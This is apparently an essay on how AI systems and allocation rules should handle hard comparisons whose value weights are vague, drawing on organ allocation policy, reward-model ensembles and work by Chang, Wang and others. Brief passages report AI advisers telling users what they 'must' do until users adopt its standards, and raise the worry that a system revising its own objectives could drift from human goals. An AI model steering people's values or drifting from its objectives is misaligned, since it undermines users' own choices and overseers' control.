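When a donor's liver becomes available, someone has to decide how far it may travel. Sending it to the sickest patient in the country reduces regional inequality but means longer journeys, which can damage the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues compared seven families of rules, using American records from 2010 and 2011. The simplest to describe, *continuous scoring*, first serves a small group of extremely urgent patients nearby and then ranks everyone else by

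urgency − λ × distance to the donor hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 28 and is 50 miles away, and another has a score of 33 and is 300 miles away. If λ, the penalty per mile, is 0.01, their totals are 27.5 and 30, and the distant patient gets the liver. If λ is 0.03, their totals are 26.5 and 24, and the nearby patient gets it. They tie when λ is 0.02. Once someone has fixed λ, the program has no hard comparisons to make. As Wang says, the trade-off is already built into the rule, and the hard choice is which rule to use.

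The researchers simulated hundreds of rules and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access that each produced. They left policymakers to choose among the Pareto-optimal rules, which form the *efficient frontier*.

Three invented rules show what policymakers would then have to decide. The regional gap measures how unequal access is between regions, and a smaller gap is better.

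| Rule | Deaths per year | Regional gap | Best if closing the gap by one point justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1,000 | 20 | fewer than 2 extra deaths |
| S | 1,020 | 10 | 2 to 40 extra deaths |
| T | 1,100 | 8 | more than 40 extra deaths |

Rules R, S and T are all on the frontier. If the public's values allow any exchange rate from 1 to 5 deaths per point, the choice between R and S is open, but T is determinately worse than either. So being on the frontier isn't enough to make a rule acceptable. If the values allow any rate from 3 to 10, S is determinately best, and the designer has no arbitrary choice to make even though the exchange rate is vague.

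The real policy for lungs shows how far evidence can settle such a choice. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how they helped design the score that has ranked American lung patients since March 2023. The score gives 25% of the weight to urgency, 25% to expected survival after a transplant, 20% to being a child, 15% to being biologically hard to match, 10% to ease of transport and 5% to having donated an organ.

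The researchers simulated 10,000 sets of weights, 20 times each, and trained a model to predict the outcomes of other sets. As they lowered the weight on transport, lungs travelled further and fewer patients died waiting, but below about 10% the extra distance saved few additional lives. The result was similar when they measured transport by cost or by the share of organs flown. These findings give a reason for the 10% figure, and the simulations also give one for the priority for children. An informal analysis had suggested that children would need 30% of the weight to always come first, but their simulated transplant rate levelled off at 15% to 20%.

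These reasons are enough to rule out 40% for transport, but hardly enough to rule out 9% or 11%. They also depend on earlier decisions. The transport curve used equal weights for urgency and survival after a transplant, as the committee had instructed. For later analyses, the committee asked for a ratio of either 1:1 or 2:1. A simulation can predict who would live under each ratio, but it can't show which ratio is right.

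Not every choice in the design is about values. Bertsimas and colleagues report that replacing the standard urgency score with a machine-learned prediction of death avoided 418 deaths a year in simulations. If the new score really predicts death better, a designer who keeps the old one needs a justification of the ordinary kind. (The liver committee kept the standard score for its first version, after statisticians advised that simulations were a poor way to compare such measures.)

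### Who is entitled to decide?

In Zeller's ball game, the person in charge of the rules can make a ball on the goal line count as a goal by declaring it one, but a spectator cannot. Zeller adds that nobody has this authority over vague words in general.

Allocation rules are partly like the rules of a game. A body with the right authority can put the nearby patient first in line, but it can't give that patient the stronger claim if the values at stake leave that open. An engineer who sets the woman's weight at 0.55 may have no authority to do either. The woman can give the engineer permission to choose a job for her, but her permission doesn't make A the better job.

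A committee of transplant professionals and patients proposed the weights for the lung score, the public commented in August 2021, and the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplants, approved them that December. For livers, OPTN invited the public to help rank the factors in the score (*Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*). McDermott and Balfour describe a further change of method, in which the committee first decides what outcomes it wants and then searches for weights that produce them. This is sensible because patients and doctors can judge the importance of deaths and distances much more easily than they can judge a weight of 10%. The work stopped in 2025, when the federal agency in charge ordered a pause that was "not a cancellation" (OPTN 2025).

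A body can have the authority to make a decision and still fail to explain it. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that in November 2025 OPTN had advanced a decision affecting lung patients without clear public communication and despite the unanimous opposition of its lung committee. The letter gives the patients' side, but if it is accurate, OPTN may have been entitled to make the decision and still have owed patients an explanation.

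Engineers of a self-driving car can explain how they set the weights in its planner, but pedestrians never authorised them to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth. Good documentation doesn't give them that authority, although a regulator's approval might.

### When does a choice inside the range need a justification?

Four features of a choice seem to create a duty to justify it, even when every alternative was equally acceptable.

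*It moves benefits between people.* The woman gets both the interesting work and the insecurity of job A, so a different weight would have changed her own mixture of goods, whereas a different λ would have given the liver to someone else. Independent simulations of the lung policy predicted more transplants for teenagers and fewer for patients aged 65 or over. An older patient can't reasonably demand proof that 10% is more correct than 11%, but can ask for evidence that both are acceptable and that nobody chose between them to favour a particular group.

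*The same sharpening applies to many users.* Suppose 1,000 people with the woman's values choose between jobs A and B. If their own choices reflected weights spread evenly over the range, about 500 would take each job. A system with a weight of 0.55 sends all 1,000 to A, and B's employer gets nobody, although B isn't determinately worse. Buyl and colleagues make a related comparison with courts, where precedents develop case by case and other judges can correct them, while a deployed model can exercise discretion the same way in millions of conversations.

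*The designer chose the sharpening for an outside reason, such as revenue.* Suppose A's employer pays for recommendations, so the designer picks 0.6. Every recommendation is still best at an acceptable weight. But at 0.6, a job that scores 8 for interest beats B if its security is above 2, whereas at 0.5 its security must be above 4. The employer could cut the job's security by almost two points and keep the recommendation. The wider the acceptable range, the more a designer can sell without making a determinately bad choice. Chang's permission to choose on outside grounds, such as saving time, needs a limit here, because the woman shares an interest in saving time but not in the designer's fee.

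*It is hidden or hard to reverse.* If she can see the weight, she can object to it or ask for a second ranking. Otherwise, she will probably mistake the result for a fact about the jobs. A choice that nobody can undo needs more justification beforehand, because objecting afterwards won't change it.

Of these features, repetition and secrecy matter only when somebody has something to lose. An assistant that writes "begin" instead of "start" in an email repeats an arbitrary choice for millions of people, who never learn why, but nobody has any reason to care. The person with something to lose is easy to overlook, because it may be someone other than the user. If a shopping assistant lists equally good products alphabetically, the order may make no difference to the shopper, but the same sellers come last every time.

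An explanation is useful even if no reason favours the chosen weight. The patient who lost the liver would learn that the rule could have gone the other way, so losing wasn't a judgement about the strength of the claim. The patient would also know to challenge the range of acceptable weights, the decision-maker or the procedure. The explanation needn't take much work. A designer can rerun the system at several acceptable weights and report which decisions change and who gains, as the lung researchers did on a much larger scale. A car doesn't have to justify each manoeuvre, since its makers can justify the weights before it drives.

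### Fixed, random and user-chosen weights

A fixed weight treats similar cases alike. Buyl and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, regard this as central to the proper use of discretion. But the same people lose every time. With λ fixed at 0.03, the patient 300 miles away loses to the nearby one, and so does everyone else in the same position.

Drawing a new λ at random for each organ spreads the losses. If every value from 0.01 to 0.03 is equally likely, each of the two patients has an even chance. This is better than tossing a coin between patients, because it never overrides a comparison that comes out the same at every λ in the range. If the distant patient's urgency were 40 instead of 33, for example, that patient would always win.

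But drawing new weights each time wastes organs and fuel, just as it wasted time and comfort in the self-driving car. A low weight on distance could send one liver on a long journey to a slightly more urgent patient, and a high weight could then keep another liver at home when a shorter journey would have reached a much more urgent one. Random weights also give people a reason to repeat a request until they like the answer, if the system lets them.

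Wang notes that randomising is quick, needs few resources and may be fairer, but partly releases an agent from accountability because the choice no longer comes from the agent's internal states. That may be true of the machine, but a designer who decides to randomise and sets the range is as accountable as one who fixes a weight.

A compromise is to draw one weight publicly by lot and keep it until a scheduled review. The draw shows that nobody picked the weight to favour anyone, and keeping it prevents the waste. This compromise doesn't spread the losses within the period, so it works better when each loss is small than when people die.

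User-chosen weights work best when the user bears the consequences. The woman is entitled to decide how much interest matters to her, and two users who get different answers can each see why. Liver patients can't choose their own λ, because each would pick the one that put them first. A car passenger falls between these cases, and can reasonably trade comfort against progress but has no authority to accept more risk on pedestrians' behalf. Designers who offer a slider must also choose its starting position, which is a fixed weight for every user who never moves it.

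## How could a system keep the indeterminacy?

A slider lets the woman set her own weighting, but the system still ranks jobs A and B as if her values determined which is better. To preserve the indeterminacy, a system has to store more than one number for each option and have a rule for when to report that neither is better. It then needs a way to choose between them, because she has to end up with one job or the other.

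Wang separates two problems. The *identification problem* is telling hard comparisons apart from ties and from clear preferences. The *resolution problem* is forming a preference where there was none by deliberating, not by picking arbitrarily. Wang argues that current AI agents can solve neither, because their designers build them to find the best option, and in a hard comparison no option is clearly best.

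### Listing the undominated options

A Pareto method keeps a separate score for each objective and never adds them up. It discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and it lists the rest. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) applies the same test to a language model's policy, meaning its overall way of answering.

Among the five offers, the method discards A, A- and C because of A+, which leaves A+ and B on the list. These two happen to be hard to compare, but the method would also list B and C if they were the only offers.

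This happens because a Pareto method treats every weight from 0 to 1 as acceptable. One job is at least as good as another at all of those weights exactly when it is at least as good in both interest and security. C beats B at weights above 0.625, so the method leaves the pair unranked, even though the woman accepts no weight that high. The method therefore leaves unranked every pair that her values leave unranked, along with many pairs that her values do rank.

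The method ranks a pair of options only when every objective favours the same one, so adding objectives tends to leave more pairs unranked. If each objective is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 2 with two objectives and 1 in 512 with ten. With ten objectives, a system that called every unranked pair "hard" would apply the label to almost every pair.

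The list also doesn't determine what a system should do. Wang notes that engineers mostly use Pareto methods to remove bad options before a later step makes the choice. If that step is a weighted sum, the sharp ordering comes back. Less familiar formulas have the same effect. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* mentions Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an option by its weakest objective and so can protect something critical, such as safety. With equal weights, A and B would both score 4, and a compromise job with 5.9 for both interest and security would win. Each option still gets a single number, and the formula adds a new fault by also giving A+ a 4, which ranks it no higher than A.

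### Several reward models that have to agree

Wang proposes an *ensemble*, a group of models that all evaluate the same options. Engineers usually combine the outputs of an ensemble by voting or averaging. Wang would instead give each reward model a different set of acceptable weights and require unanimity:

- If every model ranks the same option higher, the system prefers that option.
- If every model gives the two options equal scores, the system treats them as equal.
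- If the models' rankings conflict, the system reports a hard comparison.

Each model stands for one permissible way of weighing the objectives, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of parity. With three models for the job offers, the results are:

| Comparison | Higher at w = 0.4 | Higher at w = 0.5 | Higher at w = 0.6 | Ensemble's report | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ is better | A+ is better |
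| A and B | B | tie | A | hard | unranked |
| A+ and B | B | A+ | A+ | hard | unranked |
| A- and B | B | B | A- | hard | unranked |
| B and C | B | B | B | B is better | unranked |

The report on A and B passes the small-improvement test, since replacing A with A+ doesn't change it. A large improvement, such as raising A's security from 4 to 5.4, would change the report because all three models would then rank A above B.

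The same three models fit both vague betterness and parity, so a designer should word the report so that it is true in both cases, for example "your values don't clearly favour either job".

Wang distinguishes the ensemble from *robust optimisation*, a family of methods that also work with a range of weights. The two designs can store the same numbers and differ only in how they use them. Robust optimisation assumes that one weight in the range is correct and guards against not knowing which. A common version picks the option with the highest worst-case score. Across the woman's range, A+ scores at least 5.76 and B at least 5.60, so this version picks A+ over B without reporting anything unusual. If the compromise job were available, it would pick that job, which always scores 5.9, even though at every acceptable weight some other job scores higher.

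Storing scores also avoids a difficulty that Laitinen and Sahlgren raise in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* about teaching parity to machines. Parity is not transitive, so they think designers would have to record it for each pair of options, because, like who loves whom, it can't be worked out from facts about each one separately. For 1,000 options, that means recording 499,500 pairs, whereas an ensemble of two models can work out every hard comparison from 2,000 scores. Laitinen and Sahlgren also expect rival theories to be easier for machines because they keep value relations transitive. That advantage disappears once a system has to record what is unsettled, because indeterminacy isn't transitive either. It may be indeterminate whether A or B is better, and whether B or A+ is better, even though A+ is determinately better than A.

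Wang presents the ensemble as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and require more computation than a single model. The extra computation should be small for a planner that already scores each trajectory on comfort, progress and time to collision, because it would only have to repeat the final sum. Running several large learned reward models would require much more.

A possibly simpler method is to ask a language model whether a comparison is hard. Wang grants that the most advanced models can call a choice hard and explain the merits of each option, but argues that they are predicting how people would describe the choice, not comparing the options. This matters less for a report than Wang suggests, because if a prediction that the woman's values leave the matter open is accurate, the report is true however the model arrived at it. Accuracy is the more serious problem, since models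 often answer "neither" when the question has an answer, and there is little data that labels hard comparisons correctly.

### Where an ensemble goes wrong

An ensemble has a sharp edge, like any stored range of weights. A job with 7.2 for interest and 3.21 for security scores 5.604 at w = 0.6, just above B's 5.6, so the system reports a hard comparison. If the job's security were 3.19, it would score 5.596, and the system would report that B is better. A designer can soften this edge by using two ranges, say 0.45 to 0.55 inside 0.4 to 0.6, and having the system report "possibly hard" when only the wider range produces a conflict. This adds sharp boundaries, but crossing one changes the report less.

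Requiring unanimity also means that a single model can prevent the ensemble from ranking two options. If the designer adds a fourth model with w = 0.7, which is outside the woman's range, that model ranks C above B, and the ensemble treats an easy comparison as hard. Leaving out a model causes the opposite mistake. With weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the ensemble ranks B above the job with 3.21 for security, although her values leave that comparison open. With two objectives, the designer can prevent this by including both ends of the range. With more objectives, the acceptable weights form a region with many corners, and leaving out any of them can cause the same mistake.

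Models learned from data, rather than chosen, may fit the data without being acceptable. For example, Chawla and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 4.5 orderings to fit the language model Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which isotopes have longer half-lives. An ensemble built from those orderings would classify many of these comparisons as hard, although each has a correct answer. Training several reward models on the same human choices carries a similar risk, because the models may differ due to chance in training.

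Even a well-chosen set of weights can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a difference in facts need not match a difference in value. A tenth car is worth much less to someone than the first, and some features stop mattering above a threshold. Suppose security matters to the woman only up to 6, because any job at that level will last until she retires. B's security of 8 then counts as 6, and its scores at the three weights fall to 5.2, 5.0 and 4.8. A is now better than B at every acceptable weight, and the comparison between B and C becomes hard. An ensemble that kept the original scale would get both comparisons wrong.

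### Gaps or probabilities?

Giving machines an incomplete ordering is an older idea than the ensemble. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, proposed it for high-stakes systems, such as those that help allocate medical care. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which show that certain attractive principles can't all hold in one complete ordering. Each principle ranks one outcome above another, and together the rankings form a cycle.

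One of the two solutions Eckersley considers is to let the system leave some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that a single gap is never enough. If the principles rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, and the system gives up only the last ranking, transitivity still makes it rank X above Z. The system therefore has to leave gaps where at least two of the principles would give a ranking.

A system could also store the probability that each option is better. Any complete ordering violates at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one probability must be 1/3 or more. In a circle of n principles, at least one is violated with probability 1/n or more.

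A system with probabilities can take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next one by a required margin, and otherwise ask a person. This rule suits a system that is unsure which ordering is correct, but it works less well for the woman. If every weight in her range counts equally, A+ beats B on 62% of the range and loses on 38%. A system that requires a margin of 20 percentage points would take A+ without asking, even though the comparison is hard.

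A system with gaps in its value ordering has no rule for choosing between options the ordering doesn't rank. Eckersley says it could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search harder for a clearly preferable action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley thinks none of these is ideal but that some will be workable, depending on the application.

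### Handing the choice to a person

In a passage that Wang quotes, Chang says that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang notes in *Human in the Loop!* that people already take part in automated decisions in other ways, by launching autonomous weapons, cancelling outputs they dislike, setting weights, or letting a system learn from watching them. Under Chang's proposal, the machine would ask for input when a comparison is hard and handle the easy ones alone, provided it can recognise which are hard.

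The person's commitment would then settle the choice. Chang told Oxford's student newspaper (Cherwell, *Ruth Chang*, 2026) that the change would be expensive and would require rewiring the models' architecture. That may be right for language models, but it seems too pessimistic for systems with explicit objectives, where a designer can build an ensemble just by keeping several weightings instead of one.

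Chang is developing the design with the roboticist Nick Hawes. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. Its team includes Kit Fine, whose theory of vagueness Broome uses to argue against parity. In the project's main example, a recruitment system applies a hiring committee's criteria and flags hard comparisons between candidates. The committee then states which values matter most, and its answer affects this decision and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also working on an app in which a language model checks whether a user's choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks what they might commit to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the project as *AI and Hard Choices*. As of late 2026, the team does not appear to have published a paper that sets out the model or tests either tool, so it remains unclear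 how the system would recognise parity.

Wang objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, and that no machine responds to reasons. A self-driving car that always avoids a pedestrian does so because its ordering ranks that option higher, not because it understands why the option is better. The objection seems right, but it counts only against Chang's remark that machines should "face hard choices too". The system needs an accurate record of which comparisons are hard for the woman in order to hand the decision to her, and it can keep that record without finding any comparison hard itself.

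Deciding what the system should store after she answers is harder. Suppose she commits to security and takes B. The system could drop every weight that ranks A above B, which leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.5. If A's employer then offers A+, the comparison is hard again, because A+ beats B only at weights above about 0.476. This fits Laitinen and Sahlgren's general prediction that committing to one option over another leaves open how the first compares with a slightly improved version of the second. Each further answer narrows the range. If every answer cut it in half, seven would reduce its width from 0.2 to less than 0.002, and the system would have an almost sharp ordering.

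This ordering would more plausibly be hers than an engineer's 0.55, since it would come from her own commitments. But Chang allows people to change direction later, so the system should keep the original range and store the commitments separately, where she can withdraw them. Narrowing the range may also assume too much. Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that hard choices are particular choices, made as they come up, and a woman who puts security first in one career decision hasn't necessarily committed to doing so in every later one. A cautious system could record only that she chose B over A, but it would then have to ask her more questions.

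Asking also takes time. Wang points out that a car that asked its driver to settle every hard comparison would be dangerous, and that many automated systems exist to spare people from deciding. Laitinen and Sahlgren imagine a delivery robot that stops in the street and phones its user. That design is possible, but it limits the robot's uses. The user may also be the wrong person to ask if the choice mainly affects someone else.

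### Can the machine settle the choice itself?

When nobody is available to consult, the machine has to settle the matter itself or pick arbitrarily. Wang sets a high standard for settling it. If Sartre's student thinks for weeks and decides to fight, he has changed what he cares about, and the decision has a significance that a coin toss would lack. To do the same, a machine would have to revise its own objectives through deliberation. Some systems already adjust their reward functions, but Wang replies that they follow higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. Wang treats it as a fact that no current AI agent can change its objectives as autonomously as people do, but concedes that this is hard to prove.

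Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion from the nature of commitment. A person can create a duty by making a promise, and a chairperson, unlike others in the room, can open a meeting. Laitinen and Sahlgren call such abilities *normative powers*, and they think robots have none. If that is right, a robot that takes B gives nobody a new reason to prefer B, however elaborate its calculation.

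On this view, designers can't supply the missing commitment in advance either. They can program a robot always to choose B over A, but then it no longer identifies the choice as hard. Designers may also lack the standing to commit for anyone else. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has a kind of power over the election, but isn't casting the citizens' votes.

These arguments show that a machine can't do what Chang and Wang think people do in hard choices, but not that it chooses badly when it picks one of two jobs that are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren themselves suggest that a robot might treat both options as good enough and flip a coin. Wang agrees that an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate between Lisbon and Barcelona, though not for Sartre's student. A machine that could settle the choice by changing its own objectives wouldn't help the woman, because the objectives that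 matter are hers. Wang also worries that such a machine would be harder to understand and might drift towards goals that people don't share.

Tossing a coin for each choice can waste value over a series, so a designer could instead keep the whole set of weights for reports and use one acceptable weight, such as 0.5, as a fallback for action. If the woman doesn't answer before the deadline, the system takes A+ over B, records that the comparison was hard, and tells her that it used the fallback to decide. The system then makes the same choices as one with a sharp ordering, with the same protection from loss, but still reports the indeterminacy.

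### Looking for a better option

Before anyone chooses between the options, it may be possible to find another that makes the hard comparison irrelevant. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind.

In their model, an agent *refines* an option by splitting it into more specific versions. Suppose "take job A" could mean a permanent post in a regional office, which scores 7 for interest and 6.5 for security, or a short contract at headquarters, which scores 9 and 1.5. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to get either, the averages are 8 and 4, which are A's original scores. London and Mohseni require the averages to match in this way, so that nobody can expect an option to look better on average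 just from thinking about it. She gains by being able to choose between the versions. If she can ask for the permanent post, it scores 6.7 at w = 0.4 and 6.8 at w = 0.6, while B scores 6.4 and 5.6. The permanent post beats B at every acceptable weight, so she no longer needs to settle how A compares with B.

London and Mohseni prove that refining can reveal an option that is at least as good as every alternative on every value and better on at least one, but only by assuming that the agent already gives some probability to a range of outcomes in which such an option exists. Their standard is also stricter than the woman needs. The permanent post fails it because the post is less secure than B, yet the post ranks first at all her acceptable weights. An ensemble can apply this easier test by checking whether every model ranks the new option first.

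A system also needs a rule for when to stop searching. London and Mohseni's rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from another refinement is at least as large as the loss from making it, provided that the gains keep shrinking, but they state it for an agent with a single utility function. If the woman knew that an enquiry would turn up the two versions of A, her best available score would rise by 0.3 at w = 0.4, by 0.75 at w = 0.5 and by 0.4 at w = 0.6. If the delay lowers her score by 0.35, the enquiry is worthwhile at the two higher weights but not at the lowest, so whether to search is itself a hard comparison. A system could search only when doing so is worthwhile under every model, which would avoid wasted effort but sometimes end the search too soon.

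Some evidence suggests that people want such options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two alternatives to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether a person or OpenAI's GPT-5 had written them. But they rarely chose either in dilemmas about safety and security drawn from film plots.

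An option that no acceptable weighting ranks first may still beat each alternative on some weighting. For example, some weights rank the job with 5.9 on both scales above A and others rank it above B, but none ranks it first. A system that presents options to a person should probably compare them in pairs and keep such a compromise on the list, in case her values favour balance more than a weighted sum allows.

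A system that invents new options also needs a way to check them. Fifteen language models chose the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Choi and colleagues don't treat this difference as a causal effect, because the human-written and GPT-5-written options belonged to different dilemmas. In separate evaluations, judges generally preferred options written by language models to those written by people, but the models' options tended to be less feasible. Feasibility matters because the permanent post, for example, helps the woman only if the employer will offer it.

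### Does acting bring the weighting back?

Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that methods of this kind only postpone the problem. A system can store several objectives without ranking them, but it has to select one policy when it acts. Spizzirri sees three ways to select it. If the system weights the objectives implicitly, it reintroduces the common measure that the design was meant to avoid. If it picks arbitrarily, it can no longer claim to be aligned with human values. If it constantly defers to people, the method doesn't scale, and each answer records only what someone chose, not what they ought to value.

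The argument is sound against anyone who hopes that human values alone will determine every action. If the woman's values don't settle A against B, something else has to. But each of the three ways is less damaging than Spizzirri suggests:

- One choice of A over B fits any weight above 0.5, so it doesn't commit the system to a particular exchange rate. A fallback weight does, but the system can label it as a fallback.
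- An arbitrary pick between A and B is still faithful in choice, because neither job is determinately worse. It would abandon her values only if it ranged over C as well.
- Deferral doesn't have to be constant. The system can decide easy comparisons alone, use the fallback for trivial ones and ask her about careers. And if Chang is right about commitment, the woman's considered answer creates a reason, so it is more than a record of behaviour. (If she just taps the first button, it isn't.)

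If a system searches for an option that is best at every acceptable weight and finds one, the argument doesn't apply, because the system doesn't have to choose among the weights. Spizzirri's list omits this possibility, though a system can't count on finding such an option.

The objection is even weaker against a system's reports. A system can choose A without stating that A is better, just as a person can pick Lisbon without claiming that it beats Barcelona. Spizzirri concedes that a system can represent plural values and says the difficulty lies in action. After acting, the system can still truthfully report that "this comparison was hard, and a fallback weight decided it."

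Reporting still requires the system to make some choices. It has to put one job first on the screen, decide how long to wait for a reply, and judge which hard comparisons justify an interruption. To judge that, it must weigh the woman's time against her control over the result. She may accept a range of weights for that trade-off too, and the designer will have to pick one before the system can ask her anything.

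Spizzirri's broader complaint is about specifications that stop changing, and it applies to a stored range as much as to a stored weight. An ensemble with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 may describe the woman accurately this year. But if she has a child and comes to care more about security, all three models will be out of date, and they may all produce the same ranking even though she no longer accepts it.

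## Does keeping the indeterminacy matter for alignment?

Storing a range of weights, updating it and asking the woman about hard comparisons all take time and money. A system with one acceptable weight saves that time and money and still never takes a job that is determinately worse than another on offer. Anyone who wants AI systems to keep the indeterminacy therefore has to say what people lose without it.

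### Values that people make by choosing

Cheng reports that Chang thinks what people do in hard choices crucially determines what they value afterwards. If the woman commits to security when she takes B, security counts for more in her later choices. If a machine chooses for her, or acts on a prediction of how she would commit, she never makes the commitment. Chang concludes that the machine's values and hers will then diverge.

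The job offers show how this could happen. Suppose a system predicts that the woman would commit to interesting work, narrows its stored range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6, and takes A for her. She has made no commitment, so her own range is still 0.4–0.6. A year later, she can have either B or a version of A that scores 4.8 for security. That version beats B at any weight above about 0.444, so the system treats the comparison as settled, although she would still find it hard. It decides again without asking her, and its estimate of her values becomes less accurate.

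When an interviewer for Cherwell objected that such a system would go wrong only in hard cases, Chang compared it to well-meaning parents. They may steer their child towards a sensible career, spouse and city, but a child who always followed their guidance would become the person they wanted. The comparison fits a system that settles most of someone's important choices, but hardly fits one that only makes minor choices, such as picking a hotel.

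Some people use AI in the first way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who sought an AI's verdict on their spending, dating and careers in conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards as their own. These cases don't show how common the pattern is. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that requests for AI to decide personal questions had become more frequent in chat records that users donated.

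The argument requires only that a person's values leave a comparison open and that how she settles it affects what she values later. Both can be true without parity, if betterness is vague. On Williams's account, someone who acts on an open comparison makes up her mind, and a woman who keeps doing so in favour of security may end up accepting only weights from 0.4 to 0.5. Broome, who explains hard comparisons by vagueness, also grants that people create some of their values. If the options are on a par and Chang's account of commitment is right, settling the comparison also creates a reason, so the woman's new values are more than a habit. Epistemicism weakens the argument, because it implies that one weight was already correct before she chose.

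A defender of sharp orderings can again reply that this complaint is about who chooses, not how the system ranks. People may also be glad to give up some of their chances to commit. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes welcome when a machine's decision leaves nobody responsible. For example, a doctor with one bed and two patients might reasonably prefer not to be the one who decides.

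The reply is right about who chooses, but a system must be able to identify the important hard choices to leave them to her. A system that ranks everything has to use a cruder rule, such as asking her about every career decision. That rule would often work, but its drawback is that the system would also ask her whether she prefers B to C.

### Can designers align a system with values that have no exact weights?

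Wang's *blockage problem* arises earlier, when designers specify what a system should pursue. Many alignment methods need exact weights, and Wang thinks it would be wrong to dictate that efficiency and fairness count exactly 50:50. Even the imagined experts who agree about every value would say that no exact weights are correct. A system that treats one set of weights as correct therefore differs from those experts' judgments about which choices are hard. Wang exempts a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, which has only one value to maximise, and John Rawls's strict ordering of principles, which doesn't trade a higher principle against a lower one.

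This rules out only methods that aim at *the* correct weights. If the experts accept any weight on fairness from 40% to 60%, they can approve a system that uses 50% while denying that 50% is uniquely right. The system would still differ from them in which choices it marked as hard, but it would agree with them on every choice their values settle.

Alignment research often leaves unclear whether the aim is to match people's values or their preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. If a paper equates the two, a person's arbitrary choice between two options looks like part of what they value.

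Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning rewards from people's choices suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards for a good assistant that everyone with a stake in the matter would negotiate. Wang objects that the norms of a role can also conflict in ways that make choices hard. That seems true, but such norms can cover what to do when the values at stake don't settle a choice. For example, a good careers adviser tells a client when the decision is the client's to make, and can do so without knowing which job is better.

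In *Apples and Oranges* (2025), the legal scholar Allan McCay suggests that a system that can't rationally resolve conflicts between very different values might be only "super-ish" rather than superintelligent, and that this could slow the automation of legal work. But if a comparison has no answer, failing to find one doesn't show a lack of intelligence, and human lawyers couldn't find one either. McCay also proposes a sort of Turing test for how models handle such conflicts. The test would probably be more useful if it measured whether models recognise these conflicts rather than whether they resolve them.

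### Should people distrust a system that finds nothing hard?

If Sartre's student had easily decided whether to leave his mother, we would suspect something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make important decisions for us. Wang thinks people may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard, and calls this the *untrustworthiness problem*.

Language models do seem to hesitate less than people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and models decided which patient should get a kidney and could choose to flip a coin instead. Most models almost never took that option, and even the most hesitant one took it substantially less often than people did. (Someone may also flip a coin because the patients seem exactly equal, so this is not a count of hard comparisons.)

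If the student chose easily, that would be alarming because it would suggest that he didn't care much about his mother or the war. A machine's ease isn't the same kind of sign, since a motion planner takes a few milliseconds whether its weights are excellent or terrible. Hesitation is also easy to fake, since a developer could make a chatbot call every question difficult before answering it.

Admitting difficulty seems likely to make only some people more receptive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. It advised some participants on every decision. It told the others that it advised selectively, then gave no advice on a random subset of their decisions. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more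 of the selective adviser's advice, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement, while other participants tended to accept less. Withholding investment advice is different from saying that neither job is better, but the result suggests that a designer can't count on such statements to win everyone's trust.

### One weight for millions of people

With a weight of 0.55, a system sends every user who shares the woman's values to A, though half of them might have taken B. The mismatch is worse if the choice is between A- and B and users' decisions would reflect weights spread evenly over the range. In that case, 62.5% would take B, but the system scores A- at 6.0 and B at 5.8, so it sends everyone to A-. No one gets a determinately worse job, but most don't get the job they would have chosen.

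The joint result can also be bad even when no single choice is. A town may need people in secure, dull jobs as well as interesting ones, and its residents may determinately prefer a mixture to a town where everyone does the same work. The argument for faithfulness in choice is about one person's options, so it doesn't rule out this outcome. If developers train the next model on what users did, the data will show everybody taking A-, which will make an indeterminate comparison look settled.

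A developer could meet this objection to sharing a weight, and still keep sharp orderings, by giving each user a separate fixed weight, either learned from that user or drawn once from the acceptable range. People would then differ from one another again.

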